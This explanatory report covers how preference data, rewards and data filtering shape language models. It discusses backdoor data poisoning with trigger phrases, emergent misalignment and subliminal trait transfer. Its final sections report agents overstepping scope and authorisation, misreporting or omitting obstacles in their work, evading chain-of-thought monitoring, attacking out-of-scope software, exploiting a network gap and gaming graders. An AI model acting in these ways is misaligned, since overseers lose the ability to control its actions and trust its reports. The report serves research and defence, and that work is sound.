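Some patterns are harder to interpret. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

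The method can also reveal gaps in the data before anyone pays for labels. If both answers in every pair have the same tone, the labels can't teach a model which tone people prefer. The answers in PRISM, another of the datasets, came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in content. A developer who wants to teach a model when to refuse would need pairs more like PRISM's.

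The 32 features only partly explain people's choices. On average, they achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. There is some evidence that the features match people's reasons in the conversations they did include. When annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

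### Predicting what training will change

A feature can predict people's choices without changing the model, for example because the model already has that feature. Some researchers therefore examine the training data using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used persona vectors to check fine-tuning data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can find it by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They can then measure how far the training examples point in that direction. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that this measure correlated strongly with how fine-tuning changed the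 model's behaviour. But a developer has to name the trait first, so the method can't reveal one that nobody thought of.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to remove that restriction. They studied Dolci, the preference dataset behind Ai2's Olmo 3, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but had not yet learned from the preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activations in terms of features, then grouped the features into concepts such as refusing or using tables. They also grouped the pairs by subject.

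For a concept with a single feature, each pair gets a value u. It is +1 if the concept appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a group of pairs is

Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it.

Suppose a group has 100 pairs of answers to dangerous requests presented as fiction. In 20 pairs only the preferred answer is a refusal, and in 50 only the rejected answer is. The average is (20 − 50) / 100 = −0.30. If the average outside the group is +0.05, Δ is −0.35, so training should make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, which makes many features more common in them whatever the subject.

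Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with direct preference optimization (DPO) and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which started from particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model much. Both figures are for prompts from Dolci, and the same autoencoder measured the predicted and actual changes. The figures therefore don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

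Separate tests confirmed one important prediction, that training on Dolci would make the model comply with harmful requests more often. In many of the dataset's pairs, the preferred response complied with such a request. The model also refused fewer harmless requests after training, so Dolci had made it more willing to answer in general.

Other predictions concerned behaviour that a developer would be unlikely to test for. After training, the model praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, and it answered sensitive questions with more links, nearly all of them invented. Ai2 (2026) describes another group of pairs, which rewarded fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

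Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes plans to build the techniques into Silico, the company's commercial platform, and Aranguri also works at Goodfire. However, Ai2 publishes the Dolci dataset, along with the training recipes and intermediate versions of its models, so others can check the findings.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

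Xiao and Aranguri started from a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and compared it with the version from just before DPO. Suppose the earlier model gives answer r₀ to a prompt p and the later one gives r₁. They ran both answers through the earlier model, averaged its activations over the words of each answer, and subtracted:

behaviour vector = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀),

where a stands for the average activations. They represented each preference pair in the same way:

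pair vector = a(prompt, preferred answer) − a(prompt, rejected answer).

The first vector shows the direction in which the model's behaviour moved, and the second shows the direction in which the pair pushed it. Their cosine similarity is

(behaviour vector · pair vector) / (length of one × length of the other).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the behaviour vector is (3, 4), a pair with vector (6, 8) scores (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1. A pair with (4, −3) scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1. The first pair probably contributed to the behaviour, while the third probably reduced it.

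The researchers first used these scores to find out what had changed, comparing a random sample of pairs with real users' prompts and grouping similar results. One group showed that the model had learned to put headings in bold, and another that it gave longer replies to a simple "Hello". A third, more serious group showed that the model had begun to comply with some harmful requests when they came with an irrelevant, harmless addition, although it still refused the same requests without it. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, compared with almost never before DPO. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they present harmful requests on their own.

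To trace the cause, the researchers averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that triggered the problem and ranked all 378,341 pairs by similarity to that average. Most of the top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests, with a compliant answer marked as preferred over a refusal.

Ai2 had created those labels without human annotators, by sampling answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The best-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could plausibly favour compliance in such cases. A grader's mistakes can therefore enter training through preference data of this kind, even if the developer never uses the grader as a reward.

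High similarity doesn't prove that a pair caused the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, making the refusal the preferred answer, and then repeated DPO. They compared their ranking with a random one and two others. One used gradients to estimate how much each pair affected the model's parameters in the relevant direction, and the other used a language model's ratings of how toxic each answer was. The table gives the share of harmful answers after retraining.

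| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Similarity of activations | $30 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity rating | $500 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The original rate of harmful answers was 7.6%. Removing the 30,000 pairs most similar in activations cut that rate by 63%, and switching their labels instead cut it by 78%. This is strong evidence that the data caused most of the problem.

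The evidence that this ranking is better than the others is weaker. Both alternatives did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The margins of error account for differences between prompts but not differences between training runs, which may be large. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.2%, compared with 6.8% for 3,000, although neither should have had much effect. The gap between 2.9% and 3.6% in the table could therefore be due to chance.

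The difference in cost is clearer, but the $30 covers only the ranking. To find suitable prompts, the researchers had both versions of the model answer each of 8,000 prompts 100 times with the harmless addition and 100 times without it. Another model then judged all 3.2 million answers. A developer who already has examples of the behaviour could skip much of this work.

Switching labels also lowered the score on a test of school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.8% to 11.2%. Many of the 30,000 labels were probably right before the switch, because switching the labels of random pairs did almost the same damage. Removing pairs left the mathematics score unchanged and raised refusals only to 9.2%, a difference that may be due to chance. If a developer can't check each pair by hand, removing pairs is safer than switching their labels.

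Filtering the data by source model helped even more. Answers from a few of the 20 models appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. A variant of the method identified the four most over-represented models, and removing every pair that involved them cut harmful answers by 85%, to 1.2%, with no loss in mathematics. Developers can do this only if they have recorded which model wrote each answer.

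Xiao and Aranguri tested one family of models and one harmful behaviour, because few developers release the data and intermediate versions needed to repeat the training. They also tested only DPO, so the method may work differently for supervised fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

### Correcting the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues compared removing pairs with ways of changing the training signal. One of these, reward shaping, subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

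new reward = r − λ × s,

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the data gives a compliant answer a reward of 2.0 and a refusal 1.0, and the concept is harmful compliance, with s = 1.5 for the first answer and 0 for the second. At λ = 0.5, the compliant answer still leads by 1.25 to 1.0. At λ = 1 it falls to 0.5, and the refusal wins. A large enough λ can therefore teach refusal even where the data favours compliance.

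They tried this on four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Increasing λ made the models refuse more.

Another approach, activation steering, shifts the model's activations during training so that the unwanted concept is already present, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. The first version worked poorly because training bypassed the shift. A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompt and omits that instruction when people use the model. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. The method gave no consistent improvement on harmful requests.

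Corrections often affected more than their target. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, usually declined too. This does little harm with formatting, but a correction aimed at flattery might also make a model less polite.

Narrow behaviours were the hardest to fix. Of the four that Bhalla and colleagues targeted, including the praise for bad physics, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable decline, and they remained more common than before DPO. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers removed the matching preference pairs. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so DPO was probably strengthening something the model had already learned. Checking one dataset is therefore not enough when the same behaviour appears in an earlier one.

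### Faults that the text doesn't show

In all these cases, someone who read the right examples could see what was wrong. In two other cases, a reader could tell little from the examples about what the model will learn from them.

The first is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour much more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary from the journal's publisher, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.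 The effect also occurred in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A reviewer of such a dataset would see faulty code and might reasonably expect a model that writes faulty code. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code. The request before a faulty program can therefore determine whether the program is harmful as training data. Inoculation prompting uses the same distinction, and it did work on unwanted traits that Bhalla and colleagues had planted themselves.

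Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none convincingly reduced broad misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well. Predicting misalignment may therefore be more useful than adjusting the training run, although a developer would still have to choose the right questions.

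The second case is subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that in one test, students named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

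Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Nature Asia reports that the student produced harmful output even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Neither a human reader nor a classifier that looks for harmful content could have found the trait in the remaining numbers. This matters because developers increasingly train models on other models' output.

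Cloud and colleagues write in their summary that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model, though the publisher, describing the final paper, says "mainly". A developer could therefore reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each example and avoiding data from a suspect model that shares a base with the model being trained. Cloud and colleagues also mostly tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree.

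Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. They have found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models. If the paper is right, developers who retrain all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry about subliminal learning.

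### Tampering with a small number of documents

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model misbehaves. Attackers often aim for a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a trigger phrase appears in a prompt. Web text is an obvious target because anyone can publish it. Data used after pretraining may also be at risk, since developers often buy it from outside contractors.

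Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents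 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

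These results don't establish how many documents an attacker would need against today's largest models, which are far bigger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more documents.

Checking random samples is unlikely to catch so few poisoned examples. If 250 of OLMo 2's 378,341 pairs were poisoned, a random sample of 350 would have about a one in five chance of including any of them. Comparing the model's answers before and after training wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

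A filter applied to every example is more promising, and it doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. If it caught 95% of 250, about 13 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in these experiments. But the filter has to be able to recognise poisoned documents, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger or the intended behaviour may have no examples to train it on.

Further training on clean data also offers some protection. Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kinds make a backdoor last longest.

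In later experiments, Bhalla and colleagues showed that a developer can counteract planted data after identifying what it teaches. They altered examples for 5% of the training prompts to give a model an unwanted trait. One resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Reward shaping, activation steering and inoculation prompting all greatly reduced such traits. Removing individual words from training worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which aren't tied to particular words. But the altered data amounted to about 13,000 of Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs, and the researchers knew which trait they had planted.

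## How developers combine the methods and what decides the mix

A fault can enter a model through a reward and come back through the training data, so a developer may have to correct both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a harmless example.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Using these words in metaphors was harmless, so the increase did not seem alarming.

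The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that goblins were most common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same parameters produce every answer, so rewarding a style in one setting can change how the model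 writes in others.

The habit of mentioning creatures could also spread through the training data. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5's examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent.

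OpenAI does not state whether the Nerdy reward came from human labels or written rules. Either could have had this effect. Raters who enjoy whimsical metaphors would prefer answers that contain them, and a grader asked whether an answer is playful might treat a mention of a goblin as a sign that it is.

One critic in an online discussion called the fix fairly superficial and argued that the deeper problem was a reinforcement learning process that OpenAI poorly understood. The word filter does look superficial, since it removes only one symptom. The investigation also gave OpenAI new tools for auditing model behaviour, which could do more, but OpenAI doesn't report testing whether they would find a habit that no employee had noticed.

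Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, has tried to predict which habits reinforcement learning will spread. Let p be the share of a model's answers that show a habit. Let g be the habit's advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection estimates that the log-odds of the habit, log[p / (1 − p)], change during training at the rate

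2 × k × g × p × (1 − p),

where k is a constant for the training recipe. A habit with a positive g spreads and one with a negative g fades. At the same g, the log-odds rise about nine times as fast for a habit in 10% of answers as for one in 1%. Reusing goblin-filled answers as examples increases p, so it would speed up the spread in any later run that still rewarded goblins.

Reflection fitted k on a single run. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The equation for habits also predicted whether particular faults would grow or shrink under different rewards. It needs only a few dozen groups of scored answers from before training, but someone has to choose which habits to count.

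Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which an agent had to ask the user for missing details, and the behaviour spread to ordinary conversations, where the model began asking needless questions. Reflection responded by adding two graders with written criteria to its helpfulness reward, one to penalise unnecessary content and one to penalise withholding an answer. It used human labels to measure how precise the graders were and weighted their penalties accordingly.

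### The methods side by side

No published experiment compares all three methods under the same conditions, so this table combines evidence from separate studies. It splits dataset monitoring into filtering before pretraining and checking later data because the two have different strengths. Entries marked E rest on an experiment or a documented training run, and those marked R rest on reasoning about how the method works.

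| | RLHF | Rule-based reward model | Pretraining filter | Checks on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Which answers the model tends to give (E) | Which answers it gives where a rule applies (E) | What the model knows (E) | What examples and labels teach (E) |
| What people supply | Comparisons, often tens of thousands (E) | Rules and some hand-labelled answers, 518 in OpenAI's test (E) | A definition of the unwanted text and a way to label examples (E) | A decision about each suspicious pattern (R) |
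| Work after a policy change | New labels, a new reward model and a new training run (R) | Edited rules, refitted weights and a new training run (R) | New pretraining, or at least a new final phase (R) | A repeat of the affected later stage (E) |
| Typical failure | Rewards what raters like, such as flattery (E) | Rewards what the grader wrongly credits or the rules omit (E) | Misses harmful text or deletes useful text (E) | Misses faults that the text doesn't show (E) |
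| Ease of inspection | Low: one score without a reason (R) | Higher: a verdict on each rule (R) | Mixed: people can sample the deleted text, but its effect appears only after training (E) | High: a model can check every pair (E) |
| Resistance to later fine-tuning | Probably low (R) | Probably low (R) | High in a test on biology (E) | Probably low (R) |

The last row has the least evidence behind it. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter on only one subject, using models far smaller than today's largest. The other three rows are based on the fact that fine-tuning can change behaviour in either direction, so whoever controls the next training run can reward what the developer discouraged.

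### An open-weight model and dangerous knowledge

Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a developer worried about weapons knowledge should start with the pretraining corpus.

Filtering does not address threats, insults or research papers pasted into the prompt, and the model still has to learn how to respond to questions about pathogens. A rule-based reward can teach it to decline dangerous requests while answering ordinary biology questions. That would discourage casual misuse, although a determined user could probably remove the refusals with further training. Human comparisons are least useful for this risk, because a rater without training in biology can't tell which of two protocols would work.

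Reflection trained Beam without a filter for weapons knowledge, then tested its practical knowledge of laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as biological weapons. Beam answered 61% of the questions exactly right, the highest score among 13 open models. The test's makers say a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

Reflection still rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", because it judges a release by how much risk it adds beyond comparable open models. One such model, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7% on the same test. The test also measures knowledge rather than success in a laboratory.

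This argument has some force for a single release, since filtering Beam would not have removed anything from GLM-5.2. But every developer of open models can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none has a reason to filter. The knowledge also has legitimate uses, so a developer that filters alone ends up with a weaker product and only slightly reduces overall risk. If several developers shared a filter, each would lose less and the risk would fall further.

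### A refusal policy that changes often

Suppose the developer of a chat service decides that its model may now write mild erotic fiction but must refuse to help with a new kind of fraud. Rules suit this developer best, as long as human comparisons still supply the reward for helpfulness, because the developer can edit the rules and retrain the model without replacing human labels.

Outdated training data is the main problem that rule-based reward models don't address. Examples written under an earlier policy still teach the model the earlier behaviour, so a developer has to search its datasets whenever the policy changes.

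Reflection generates safety training examples with its own version of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024. A model receives the safety policy and a request, then writes several answers with reasoning. A judge discards answers that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Another model rewrites the reasoning so that it doesn't simply recite the policy, and Beam trains on the results without seeing the policy. This makes the examples easier to replace, because Reflection could generate new ones the same way after a policy change. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the supervised fine-tuning examples at this stage.

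In reinforcement learning, a judge then passes or fails each reply. A reply to a harmless request passes if it answers, and a reply to a harmful one passes if it refuses or redirects the user. For jailbreaks, the judge also sees the harmful request in plain form, so the jailbreak's wording is less likely to mislead it. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

This training made the model refuse more of both kinds of request. Reflection then merged the model with another version of Beam that had been trained for coding and reasoning. It did this through distillation, in which one model learns to match the word probabilities of others. Distillation reversed much of the increase in refusals.

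| Stage | Refusing or redirecting harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |
| Both together | +3.5% | −1.6% |

These are relative changes, and the calculation in the last row assumes that each figure compares a stage with the one before it. A developer that tested the model only after reinforcement learning would have misjudged both kinds of error. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

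Even an edited rule needs a training run before it affects users, so developers often make urgent changes outside the model. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the government lifted the limits after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks.

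External safeguards also let a company apply two policies to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. If the company trained both policies into the model's parameters instead, the model would have to work out who it was talking to.

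Classifiers can over-refuse as well. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than the previous version. That figure alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests got through.

### A product judged on tone and care

An assistant for people caring for a sick relative has to sound considerate, and nobody can write a complete list of what that involves, so most of the reward should come from human comparisons.

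Reflection's work on Beam's conversational style shows how much upkeep this takes. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new labels on answers to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators judged each pair of answers, and Reflection averaged the judgments of the three who agreed most. As the model improved, annotators went from caring most about whether an answer covered every part of the question to caring more about whether it stayed focused. Fixed weights would have kept rewarding coverage after that change.

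Reflection used the labels to calibrate a grader, not to train the policy directly. The grader compared each of the policy's answers with another model's answer on nine qualities, including tone, clarity and correctness. It followed a written rubric, as in a rule-based reward, but Reflection judged the quality of the rubric by human preferences.

In Reflection's first attempt, quality peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the grader. A stronger grader, better answers for comparison and fixes for specific exploits produced steadier gains. Reflection also subtracted a penalty for length because the grader favored longer answers. Human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2 in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% predicted from its automated tests.

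This approach can still miss problems. Averaging the three most similar judgements makes the labels more stable, but the two annotators left out may be the ones who noticed that a reply sounded cold. People who compare single answers can't see whether a user has become dependent on the assistant over several months. Raters may also reward flattery, as ChatGPT's users probably did before the GPT-4o rollback.

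The other methods can cover part of this. Written rules suit fixed duties, such as never claiming to be human or always responding to a mention of suicide. Developers can also check the preference data before training to see whether annotators are rewarding agreement or reassurance. To detect long-term dependence, they need to study real users, because it doesn't appear in any single answer.

### What developers disclose

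Reflection published more about its mix than most developers, including the share of safety tasks in reinforcement learning (5%) and the rules for scoring them. Google DeepMind gives much less detail about Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. The company says in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that it filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. It also filtered the data used later in training, removing toxic answers, some personal information and examples in which the model misidentified itself.

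Google also lists the content its safety policies forbid, such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for causing real-world harm. It describes the training that enforces these policies only as "train-time mitigations", and otherwise refers readers to its approach for Gemma 3. It reports major improvements in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals, but its safety section gives no rates for either.

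OpenAI's announcements can be even briefer. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained these two cheaper models "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra", its flagship.

System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, contain more test results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's card for two models from November 2026. OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. The quoted statement doesn't indicate whether OpenAI changed labels, rules, examples or an external classifier.

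Outsiders can't measure what each method contributes without versions of the model that leave out individual methods. Testing every combination of three methods would take eight versions, four trained on a filtered corpus and four on an unfiltered one. The developer would have to pretrain the model twice, then run the later training four ways on each pretrained model. No company has published such a test on a flagship model, and the cost is an obvious reason.

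Results by stage are easier to publish, but they don't separate the methods' effects. Beam's reinforcement learning combined a safety judge, a reward calibrated to human preferences and many other tasks, so its −10.5% for harmless requests can't be attributed to any one of them.

Comparing different companies' models is even less informative because model size also affects the results. In an early version of its recipe, Reflection increased the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. An outsider who saw only the two finished models might have attributed the improvement to better rules or labels.

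OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could check claims that no one can test through a public product. Other researchers will still depend on what the assessors publish. Releasing intermediate models and data, as Ai2 does for its open models, would let anyone check such claims.

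### How far the methods reach for agents

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to complete complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what work it had done. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, or misreported its actions.

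The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

Suppose, for example, that finishing a task earns 1 point. An agent that stays within its permissions finishes 50% of the time, and one that uses a forbidden tool finishes 90%. A grader subtracts 1 point for each violation it detects, but detects only 30% of them. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for obeying it, so training favours the violation. The grader would have to detect more than 40% of violations for obeying the rule to earn more.

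The developer could raise the penalty to 6 points instead. But if the grader also wrongly flags 10% of permitted attempts, obeying the rule earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average. Giving up immediately earns 0, so training now favours it. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for GPT-6.1 Astra, and this example doesn't explain what went wrong with that model.

OpenAI may not know the cause either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for future versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI expects later training to fix the problem, but it doesn't show that later training caused it.

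All three methods are hard to apply to agents. Beam's training tasks with a simulated user averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and a human rater would struggle to compare two records of that length. A grader has to see the actions as well as the final report, or the agent can earn reward by leaving a violation out of the report. Filtering a corpus doesn't help much with permissions, because opening a website may be fine in one task and forbidden in another. Checking the later data is more promising. Reflection examined its agents' example runs to confirm that they had earned their scores by completing the task rather than by taking a shortcut.

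A model that knows a rule may still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

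Later results are mixed. OpenAI built a test modelled on the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, exceeded its assignment in less than 1% of runs, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. But according to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

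Developers therefore also restrict what an agent can reach, including during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It paused training of its most capable models, then resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models.
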